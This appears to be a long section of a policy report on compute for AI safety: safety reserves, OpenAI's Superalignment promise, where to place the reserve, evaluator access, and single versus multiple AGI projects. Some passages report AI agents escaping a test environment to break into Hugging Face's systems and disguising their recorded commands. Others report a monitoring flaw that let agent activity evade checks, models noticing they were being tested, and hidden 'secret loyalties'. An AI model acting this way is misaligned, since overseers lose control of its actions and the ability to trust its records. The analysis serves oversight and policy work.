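Computing hardware makes up about $2.6 billion of the $3.8 billion cost of the developer's reserve, and the rest is mostly buildings and power equipment. If the developer did not need the hardware for a year, it could save about $850 million by waiting to buy it. If it bought the chips immediately and left them idle, it would also lose the value of using them or renting them out, which would bring in about $1.7 billion a year at $1.60 an hour for each H100 equivalent.

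Compute becomes more expensive in some years. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from April 2026, reports that H100 rental prices had risen by 40% as demand for AI soared. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median advertised price for the newest generation of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The mix of chips on offer also changed, so this doesn't measure the price of the same chip over time. The median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

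Prices for the same product show the danger more clearly. Amazon's price for prepaid blocks of H100 time rose from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a company blog. A fund that waited those two months would have bought 13% less compute with the same money. A developer that expected such shortages could contract for later capacity at a fixed price, though the supplier would charge for taking on the risk.

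Cotra suggested two other protections for a funder. It could buy shares in Nvidia or other companies that would gain from higher chip prices, or it could own chips and rent them out until it needed them. A developer could do something similar to the second option by giving safety researchers a pre-emption right, which would let other teams use the safety reserve until the researchers asked for it back. The chips would stay in use in the meantime, but the other teams might come to depend on them and resist returning them.

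Reserving a share of the company's compute for safety work avoids much of the problem. Safety researchers also get a share of new chips as the company buys them, so they don't have to guess when to buy.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

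Six people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received anything close to the promised compute (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Managers routinely refused the team's requests for more chips between reviews. One source said the shortage prevented the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

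The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. But Leike had made the same complaint publicly, writing that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". After his resignation, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran OpenAI, said that safety work had to match the importance of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical work about future ones.

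The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Either of the first two would have become a smaller part of OpenAI's work over time, because the promise covered only the compute that the company had secured by July 2023. Suppose a company makes the same promise and its total compute doubles every year:

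| Year | Share of current compute, if the promise means 20% each year | Share of current compute, if it means 5% each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

If OpenAI had planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, it could have given the team very little by May 2024 without breaking its promise. But that schedule would not explain why it closed the team and turned down requests for far less than 20%.

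Several sources said the team's problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Altman, who soon returned. They said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortages had begun much earlier. In either case, the team's compute depended on managers who were also responsible for the rest of the company's research.

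### Would a new promise last?

Developers have since weakened other safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. A developer that will not pause unless its rivals do might also keep its safety reserve only if they keep theirs.

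The index graded nine companies, and Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The titles of its 37 indicators include technical safety research and support for outside safety researchers, but none refers to the share of compute a company gives to safety. A company's grade is therefore a poor guide to the size of its reserve.

Cotra thinks that if the companies' plans to use AI for safety research fail, the most likely reason is that they won't devote enough AI labour to it. At the time of the interview, she said, they had made no real numerical claims about how much AI labour would go to safety at the critical time. She imagined a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers assigning only 100 of them to safety. That would be 0.1% of its AI labour, compared with the 10% that the developer here reserves.

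A pause in training could make much more compute available. Pausing a 600 MW training run for two weeks would free as much chip time as the developer's safety reserve provides in 12 weeks. But product teams and other experiments could take those chips first, and staff who moved to safety work during the pause might then have no more compute than before. The same could happen in a pause like OpenAI's partial halt of work on Astra in August 2026, unless managers decided in advance who would get the free chips.

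Governments could require companies to reserve compute for safety, but they would have to define safety work. In the August study, one of the ten goals was to stop models from inventing facts, which would also make them more useful to customers. A company could meet a 20% target by counting such work and leave little compute for safety research with no commercial benefit. Cotra thought regulators would need much more technical knowledge than they have now to check what each team was doing. Her interviewer suggested that companies could instead agree among themselves to reserve half their compute, but she thought such an agreement would probably conflict with competition law.

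She would prefer companies to increase safety's share gradually as AI improves, because large organisations find sudden changes difficult. They could show whether this was happening by reporting how much of their staff time, internal AI use and model training went to safety. For example, a developer that raised its reserve by two percentage points every six months could go from 10% to 20% in two and a half years. Outsiders would notice a missed step within months, whereas under its four-year promise OpenAI could say that most of the compute was still to come.

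## Should the safety reserve sit with the training cluster or apart from it?

Most safety work can run beside the training cluster or hundreds of kilometres away, if researchers can get the newest weights quickly. Location matters less than who has the power to take the chips away from safety work. A separate site can keep that work going when the main cluster closes, but distance doesn't make it harder for managers to reassign the chips.

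These conclusions come from reasoning about the developer with 1 GW, not from tests of real layouts. The evidence is indirect and concerns how shared clusters handle small jobs and how AI companies treat outside evaluators.

### Three places for 100 MW

The developer's 100 MW reserve could be a share of one campus, one of ten sites, or a tenth of every site. Suppose again that every site works 99% of the time and that outages are independent:

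| Placement | Loss when one site closes | Time with no reserve | Time when training runs with no reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of one campus | The whole reserve and all training | 1% | None |
| One of ten sites | The whole reserve if it is the safety site, otherwise nothing | 1% | 1% |
| A tenth of every site | A tenth of the reserve | Practically none | Practically none |

As with training compute, spreading the reserve does not change the average loss. It replaces a rare loss of all 100 MW with small losses about 10% of the time. A grid failure or software fault that stopped all ten sites would disable the whole reserve in any layout.

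If the safety reserve shares a campus with the training cluster, an outage stops both, so the new model makes no progress while nobody can test it. Copies serving users from other sites would keep running, though perhaps without their usual monitoring. If the reserve has its own site, outages there could leave training running without a reserve for three or four days a year. The developer could pause training on those days, or let safety researchers use 11 MW from each of the other nine sites until the safety site reopened.

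### Weights and software

Safety researchers need the newest model because its behaviour can change during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of OpenAI's o3 model in which signs that the model knew it was being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during reinforcement learning. The paper also warns that some bad behaviour may be visible halfway through training but not in the finished model, so researchers need many versions of the model.

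Distance is a small obstacle to this. At 16 bits per weight, the developer's 26-trillion-parameter model takes up 52 terabytes, which a 0.6-terabit-per-second link could carry in about 12 minutes. Researchers could also send their tests to the training site and get back only the model's answers.

Security is a larger obstacle. If the developer trained on one campus and moved its reserve elsewhere, it would have to guard two copies of the weights, and its yearly risk of theft would rise from 2% to about 4% on the earlier assumptions. If it trained across ten sites, each would already have a copy. The draft SL5 standard would also require a courier to carry the weights between sites. Daily deliveries would be enough for most tests, but not for monitoring the developer's AI agents as they work.

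Researchers also need access to the software the developer actually uses. In March 2026, one person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Changing a single setting made agents' activity look as if it came from somewhere else, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR said the flaw would have been very hard to see without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Testing a simplified copy of the software at a separate safety site might never have revealed it. Remote access to the live systems could work as well as being on site, but the developer would have to allow it.

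### How much does pooling save?

Sharing chips also reduces waiting, because one group can use them when another has nothing to run. Suppose the safety reserve has ten 10 MW slots, each able to run one job at a time. Jobs arrive at random and last a day on average, and the slots are busy 80% of the time. Another research group has ten slots of its own and the same load.

The Erlang C formula, which comes from the study of telephone exchanges, gives the chance that a new job has to wait. With *c* slots, of which *A* are busy on average, the chance is:

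*Q* / (*S* + *Q*)

*S* = 1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*^(*c* − 1)/(*c* − 1)!

*Q* = (*A*^*c*/*c*!) × *c*/(*c* − *A*)

The terms of *S* are the relative chances of finding no jobs in progress, one job, two jobs and so on, up to one fewer than the number of slots. *Q* covers every case in which all the slots are busy. With ten slots and eight busy on average, *S* is about 2,136 and *Q* about 1,479, so a job has to wait 41% of the time. Multiplying that chance by the average job length and dividing by *c* − *A* gives the average wait:

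| Arrangement | Slots in the queue | Chance of waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sites with a separate queue at each | 1 | 80% | 4 days |
| The whole safety reserve in one queue | 10 | 41% | 4.9 hours |
| The reserve pooled with the other group's chips | 20 | 26% | 1.5 hours |

Alternatively, the two groups could use the gain to save money. With 19 shared slots instead of 20, a job would have a 37% chance of waiting, still below the 41% each group had separately. The developer could therefore do without 10 MW, worth about $380 million.

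A developer can spread the reserve over ten sites without causing four-day waits by keeping one queue for all ten and sending each job to whichever slot is free. The reserve then works like a single pool of ten slots. The exception is a job that needs more than 10 MW, or about 12,000 H100 equivalents, on one fast network, which would have to displace other work at its site.

### Why sharing can leave safety work waiting

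The formula assumes that jobs start in the order they arrive, but developers often put training first. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) examined six months of records from two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory, with 4,704 GPUs in total. Evaluation jobs were small and short, yet they waited longer than any other kind. The laboratory had reserved most of its GPUs for pretraining and ran evaluations at low priority on the rest.

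In one of the two clusters, evaluations made up 92.9% of jobs and used 0.8% of the computing time. The laboratory could have doubled the compute for evaluations with less than 1% of the cluster. Many of these jobs measured general model quality, so they are only a rough guide to safety work. But they show that small jobs can wait a long time even when speeding them up would take very little compute.

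A guaranteed number of chips does not always solve the problem. *HiveD*, by Zhao, Han and colleagues, found that some teams in shared clusters waited longer than they would have with a private cluster of the same size. Each team's quota set how many GPUs it could use but not which ones, and jobs run best on chips that are close together. In one example from the *HiveD* slides, a job ran five times slower when its chips were in different machines, although it used the same quota. A safety team with a tenth of every site could have this problem unless its 10 MW at each site were a fixed block of neighbouring chips.

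Schedulers can also clear chips for an important job. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) describes one that reserves machines for large training runs. In a simulation based on real job records, the scheduler received notice at 18:00 that a run would start at 22:00. It stopped placing long jobs on the machines the run would need, and almost all of them were free in time. A developer could use the same method to clear chips for safety tests before a planned release. Incidents can't be planned for, so safety researchers would need the right to interrupt jobs immediately.

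A safety team's right to compute in a shared cluster depends on managers honouring it. OpenAI's managers repeatedly refused requests from the team that was supposed to get a fifth of the company's compute. A shared pool makes such refusals easy, because a product launch or a training run that is behind schedule can always use the chips immediately.

### When the main cluster is part of the incident

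In July 2026, OpenAI's internal models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved. According to Charnock and colleagues, about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the records because test machines had been reset or stopped early. In roughly 7% of the records that the investigators reviewed, agents used tricks that could make the recorded commands differ from what they actually did.

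The developer should therefore keep its monitors and their records on machines that the monitored agents cannot control. These machines can be in the same building as the training cluster, as long as they have separate accounts and a restricted network connection. Moving them to another site adds little protection if the same administrator account works at both sites.

Keeping the safety reserve at a separate site helps when the main cluster has to close. If the developer only pauses training, investigators can still use the chips there. But if the developer cuts the power, or suspects that an intruder still controls the machines, investigators cannot safely use any of them, even with a right to pre-empt other work. They could still use a separate reserve to reread the agents' records within days, provided that the developer had stored copies there.

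Investigators may also need the model after everyone else has lost access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks because it had failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, then used those failures to build new tests. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not query the model involved, which limited what they could find out. A shutdown plan should therefore let safety staff run a suspect model on isolated chips without an internet connection.

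### Who could hold the key?

Separate authority means that someone other than the managers who need chips for training or products must agree before they can use the reserve. The holder of this key could be inside or outside the company:

| Key holder | Access to weights it needs | What could stop the developer from overriding it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Use of every new version | Company rules, which managers can change |
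| Board committee | None | Directors' legal duties and their power over managers |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Use of new versions on the company's machines | A contract and the threat of publicity |
| Government institute | Use of new versions, perhaps with a secure copy | A law, if one exists |
| Public compute programme | A copy on public machines, or none for research on open models | Public ownership of the chips |

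An internal safety team can act fastest, since it already has access and can decide at any hour whether to interrupt a job, but it is also the easiest to overrule. Charnock and colleagues warn that a senior employee responsible for safety may lack the authority to make a company act on findings that would cost it a lot.

A board committee has more authority but could not approve every job. It could set a standing rule giving the safety team immediate use of the chips, and require its own consent for any lasting cut in the reserve. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission in decisions on safety and security. That might stop the directors from giving reserved chips to a product team, but only if they accepted that the reserve was a safety matter. They would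 also need reliable figures on who was using the chips, and METR has found that developers vary in how thoroughly they track internal compute use.

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published that November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering access to model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

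OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators are narrower than its promise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that Apollo's team of six will stay for four months and that Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. METR's first alignment assessment covers one large reinforcement learning run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve team members and choose which staff they meet. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the founder of a safety research group complained that the evaluators could not read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet, that evaluators could ask to meet other staff, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

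Evaluators on these terms could not protect a reserve. If managers took the chips, evaluators could at most publish a complaint, and only if their terms allowed it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with talks in early October who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic answered that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, though it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

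Giving evaluators full control of the reserve would create another problem, because they would be judging work whose compute they had allocated themselves. A narrower power would suit them better. The developer could promise not to reduce the reserve without telling them, and let them publish how much compute safety work had received.

A government institute could have stronger powers, but for now it relies mostly on cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's voluntary agreements with the US and UK institutes. The first US agreements, in 2024, gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. They gave it no claim on the companies' chips. The US government's newer cybersecurity tests are also voluntary, and Campus Technology's *White House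 Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that their standards are secret. In September, AI companies signed an accord at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) says the accord signalled no government regulation for now.

Other industries have stricter rules. Charnock and colleagues point out that US slaughterhouses may not process animals for food unless a federal inspector is present. A comparable law could allow a developer to train its largest models only while the safety reserve was available. If a dedicated safety site worked 99% of the time, the rule would halt training for about one day in a 100-day run. It would also give managers a strong reason to keep the reserve working.

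Under a public compute programme, a government would own the chips and lend them to safety researchers. The developer could not take those chips for a product launch, but it could still refuse to provide its model. The programme would therefore suit research on open models, which includes most of the August study of automated alignment research. For work on a frontier model, the developer would have to put a copy on public machines and trust the government to guard it, or let researchers query the model remotely. Remote queries would run on the developer's chips, so the developer would again control how much compute researchers got.

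### Compute for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have lacked access more than chips. The Hugging Face investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices and eventually spent six. They could not read everything themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues put the cost of this analysis at roughly $400,000 in AI usage fees.

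That is a large bill for a non-profit but a small one for a frontier developer. At the earlier rate of $1.60 an hour for each H100 equivalent, $400,000 would rent the whole 100 MW reserve for about two hours. A tenth of the reserve, set aside for outsiders, would provide the same amount of chip time in less than a day. The investigators also needed better tools and access to the model, so more compute would not have solved every problem.

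Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators had too few resources. OpenAI has since promised Apollo and Transluce the compute they need for independent tests. The agreement refers only to "agreed" resources for METR. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in what they could see the week he left.

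Evaluators' funding can also make them dependent on the company they assess. METR's *Featured Research* says it accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have provided access and free model use. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for that work directly and that the two companies already have a business partnership. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they examine.

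The developer could reduce this dependence by giving evaluators a fixed amount of chip time for a year, which it could not withdraw after an unwelcome finding. Evaluators should also be able to choose their own tests without asking for more compute each time. But if the tests run on the developer's machines, its staff may see them in advance and prepare the model. Evaluators would therefore need private accounts and storage on the reserve. The developer's security team could see how much data leaves, but not the questions evaluators plan to ask.

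## Should frontier compute have one owner or several, and lie in one country or several?

Merging the leading developers into one project would make AI safer only if the project used its lead to slow down and outsiders could still check its power, and neither is certain. Spreading compute over several countries is easier to justify, because a developer can choose what it sends abroad and keep its newest weights at home.

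The number of projects and the number of countries are separate choices:

| | One country | Several countries |
|---|---|---|
| One project | A US government project | An international project with shared data centres |
| Several projects | Competing companies that build mainly in the United States, as now | Competing companies that build across a group of allied states |

### Who holds the compute now

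No developer comes close to controlling the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the compute operating at the end of 2025, counting research, training and serving users. The estimate starts from OpenAI's own figures for its data centres' power capacity, which grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later. If OpenAI's chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling, 1.9 GW could run about 1.7 million H100 equivalents.

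The world total is less certain. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, but buyers need time to install them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and OpenAI used 11% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and OpenAI's share was just under 15%.

In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) published firmer estimates for the five US developers with the most compute. The last column here assumes that 16 million H100 equivalents were running:

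| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the total. If installation took six months, their share would be 51%, so the claim in May that they probably used less than half is likely true but not certain. The developer with 1 GW would have been about level with Anthropic.

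Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checked the power-based estimate for OpenAI by dividing the company's reported cloud spending by rental prices. The result was 1.64 million H100 equivalents, close to that estimate.

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most of the hardware is also in the United States. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that the country had about three-quarters of advanced AI computing clusters in 2025, compared with 14% in China and less than 5% in the European Union. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies a smaller share, just over 5%, but it measures chip ownership,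 not the location of large clusters.

Compute could end up with a few developers even if no government merged them. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples. Their combined share would reach about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five.

### What one project could achieve

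Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that its publisher calls rough, compares a single project with several competing ones. The main argument for merging them is that competitors have a reason to hurry and skimp on safety. Some developers' promises to pause depend on what rivals do, which supports the argument. A merged project would have no Western rival to wait for before pausing, though teams inside it might still compete.

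A merger would also leave fewer organisations that could make a catastrophic mistake. If each of five independent projects had a 2% chance of losing control of a disastrous model, the chance that at least one did so would be 9.6%, compared with 2% for a single project with equally good standards. But a project without competitors would have fewer skilled outsiders looking for its errors, so its standards might slip. A single project would still be safer than five as long as its own risk stayed below 9.6%. That threshold would be lower if the five projects used similar methods, because they would then tend to make the same mistakes.

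Security is the third argument. Like a single campus, one project would have fewer systems to defend but might attract more serious attacks. It would also have easier access to government protection. Forethought notes that larger projects have more people and buildings, so a very large merged project could give thieves more openings than several small ones. The US government could also protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves.

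### Would a merged project speed up or slow down?

Supporters of a merger hope it would lengthen the US lead over China and that the merged project would use some of that lead to work on safety. The five developers together had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, so pooling would equal roughly 11 months of that growth. This would be a one-time gain, although a government could increase it by taking chips from cloud customers and advertising systems.

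Reorganisation could easily use up those 11 months. Forethought expects a merged project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive. China might respond by merging its own developers, or by trying to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Suppose the United States starts with a lead of six months. The gain from pooling is 11 months in each row of this table, and the other figures are assumptions:

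| Case | Time lost to reorganisation | Time China gains | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient merger, no Chinese response | 3 months | 0 | 14 months |
| Slow merger, no Chinese response | 12 months | 0 | 5 months |
| Efficient merger, strong Chinese response | 3 months | 9 months | 5 months |
| Slow merger, strong Chinese response | 12 months | 9 months | China leads by 4 months |

A shortage of chips may limit how far China could respond. Chinese companies own just over 5% of 20 million H100 equivalents, or about a million, so even combining them all would give a single project less compute than OpenAI used. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that China probably made only 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025. Chinese developers could make up part of the difference with better training methods or stolen weights.

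This evidence makes the cases in the first two rows of the table more likely, which favours a merger. It also makes the merger less necessary, because a country that is already far ahead can slow down without first extending its lead.

A slow project gives safety researchers more time if no rival is close, and some people might favour a merger for that reason alone. But if a rival is only a few months behind, the delay could give it the lead. The case for a merger therefore depends on both how fast the merged project would move and how far behind its nearest competitor is.

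The project would also have to be willing to spend its lead on safety. Forethought warns that a government that merged its developers to beat China might find it politically harder to pause. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic backed slowing development, but President Trump rejected the idea because of competition with China, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A US project founded under that policy would probably not have used its lead this way.

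### Checks on power

The main argument for keeping several projects is that one project could give a small group too much power. As long as several companies have similar models, each has experts who can recognise misconduct by the others. Competition also pushes the companies to sell their best models to the rest of society, whereas a merged project could keep its best models to itself.

At the extreme, a few people could use such a project to seize control of a country. They might build "secret loyalties" into a model, so that it followed their instructions while appearing to serve everyone. Forethought thinks these loyalties would be easier to hide in a single project, because fewer independent experts could expose them. The project would also work closely with the US government, which would remove one of the institutions that might resist a coup.

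A government could build limits into the project's design, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models, publishing its risk assessments, and barring it from political lobbying or buying media companies. But a government can repeal a rule more easily than it can recreate a competitor. Forethought had seen no plan that seemed strong enough to restrain a project once it had become very powerful.

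Several projects can restrain one another only if they remain close in capability. One proposal would require the leader to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. Effective compute measures both the amount of calculation and the efficiency of the training methods. If, as earlier estimates suggest, compute for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year and methods become three times as efficient each year, a tenfold gap is about 11 months of progress, so rivals could buy a model about that far behind the best.

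Competition can also improve safety. Developers may publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals, look for faults in rivals' systems, and make safer products if customers want them. Customer demand improves safety only if customers can tell which products are safer, and for the most dangerous failures they probably can't.

The two sides disagree mainly about these questions:

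| Question | One project is better if | Several projects are better if |
|---|---|---|
| Racing at home | Regulation fails to restrain competing developers | Regulation or competition over safety restrains them |
| Racing with China | China cannot respond and the project uses its lead | China speeds up or the project refuses to pause |
| Security | Only one project can get enough protection | The government can protect several |
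| Power | Outsiders can enforce limits on the project | The project can ignore its limits once it is powerful |

Forethought concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it stresses that this is very uncertain. Its judgement rests partly on an estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. If merging the Western projects cut that risk by a fifth but added five percentage points to the risk of a lasting dictatorship, the net effect would depend on how large the risk from misaligned AI was to begin with. At 10%, the merger would reduce it by two points, less than the five points added to the risk of dictatorship. At 40%, the merger would reduce it by eight points, more than the five added. People who consider the two outcomes equally bad could therefore disagree about a merger solely because they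 estimate the risk from misaligned AI differently.

A government that could run one project responsibly could probably also regulate several, so Forethought thinks the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects. It suggests two compromises. A central project could do only pretraining and safety testing, then share its models with competing companies. Alternatively, the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training much more capable models.

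Public debate has focused on ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for public ownership, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control. According to CoinGape, Trump told TIME that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, as the government did in the chipmaker Intel. The government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of Intel and received no board seat. Similar stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic would not change the number of projects and would give the government little direct control over either company.

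### One project with several governments

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes that several countries build AGI together, to get the benefits of a single project without giving one country sole control. The model is Intelsat, an organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved them. The developer's 100-day run, at 6.4 × 10²⁷ operations, would need approval.

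The ban matters because pooling compute alone would not create a monopoly. By the central estimate, the five leading US developers used only about 38% of the world's AI compute, and other companies could use the rest to start rival projects.

Votes would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would be reserved for countries that followed the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other members. The United States could therefore decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block them but would need partners to pass them.

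That check could fail because any shares companies bought would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% on sale, and the project counted only the remaining shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds. The summary of the plan also requires six of the nine founders to agree to any major decision. The draft treaty text omits this condition, although it might be the allies' only real protection.

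The plan would also divide physical control, with half the compute in the United States, half in other founding countries, and kill switches available to all the founders' leaders. If any of the nine governments could use the switch alone, and each had a 1% yearly chance of doing so by mistake or in a quarrel, the chance of a shutdown would be 8.6% a year. Forethought mentions an alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. A mistake would then do less damage, but no single government could stop the whole project.

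Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, perhaps using Shamir's secret sharing, which treats the encryption key as one point on a hidden curve and gives every member a different point. With a suitably chosen curve, any six of the nine members could reconstruct the curve and recover the key, while five would learn nothing about it. This would stop one government from taking a stored copy and using it alone, but it would not protect a copy already running in its territory.

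The plan's author tentatively favours an international project over the realistic alternatives, but worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power, and has become more hesitant since writing the plan. The United States would also have to give up some control over an industry it already leads. Sharing costs may not persuade it, but a threat from allies to withhold chipmaking equipment might. Forethought considers such threats much more plausible if governments believe that AGI is close.

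### Putting compute abroad

A developer can also place sites in several countries without sharing ownership. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) sets out the security questions this raises for the United States, mainly which kinds of work a company can safely place in which countries. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funded this first paper.

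Even a friendly host government may have legal powers to demand data or change how a site operates. If the developer trained one model across its ten sites, every site would hold a copy, so a single host with such powers could threaten the whole model.

Governments also gain leverage once a developer has built something expensive that it cannot move. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this to the influence of oil exporters, and think that even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI compute would give a country real influence if it could credibly switch that compute off. If a developer had ten sites of equal size and three were in one foreign country, it could lose 30% of its compute in a dispute with that country. If those three sites were in three different countries, it could lose only 10% in a dispute with one of them, but it would have three governments to satisfy.

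Export rules give the United States some leverage over host countries in return. A country that seized a data centre would still depend on foreign suppliers for new chips, and its models would fall behind without updates from the developer. But it could keep any weights stored there, and a later export ban would not recover them. The same rules could also hurt the developer if the US government stopped it from sending replacement chips to its own foreign site.

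War could interrupt access if the host wanted the chips for its own forces or an enemy attacked the site, as Iran did in the Gulf. Brookings points out that an agreement with a host government cannot guarantee a building's physical safety. If too much American compute were in one dangerous region, the United States might also feel obliged to defend it.

### What faster construction is worth

The main commercial reason to build abroad is speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100 MW AI data centre, the size of each of the developer's ten sites, in ten countries. In the United States it would be worth about $10 billion over its lifetime, and these changes would reduce that value:

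| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Doubling of electricity prices | $441 million |
| Loss of state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |

The model relies mostly on public data and debatable assumptions, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact amounts. A one-year delay at all ten sites would cost about $5.4 billion in total.

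Before accounting for the war with Iran, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that a project takes about 22 months in the UAE and 24 in the United States. By their figures for delay, finishing two months sooner is worth roughly $120 million for a 100 MW site. The site costs about $3.8 billion, so an extra 3% chance of losing it over its lifetime would cancel that gain. The extra risk in the Gulf seems higher than that after the strikes of March 2026. But if slow grid connections or local opposition delayed the American site by a year, building in the UAE would save 14 months, and the developer could accept a much larger risk.

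The Gulf could easily power this developer. 1 GW of IT equipment and its cooling would use about 12 terawatt-hours a year, around 1.5% of the roughly 800 terawatt-hours that the Gulf states produced in 2023. Powering the whole industry would be harder, since AI data centres may need hundreds of terawatt-hours a year by 2030. The region also has plenty of capital, but its governments have close ties to China and an interest in using AI for surveillance.

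Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore recommend a loose coalition of democracies that would approve one another's projects quickly and agree on safety standards and incident reporting. The main US allies and India together generate almost twice as much electricity as the United States. They could also supply capital, and spreading construction among them might reduce local opposition in each. But many of them build slowly, and Germany came last in the ranking. Finland, Canada and India look more promising because all three would overtake the United States if American projects slipped by a year.

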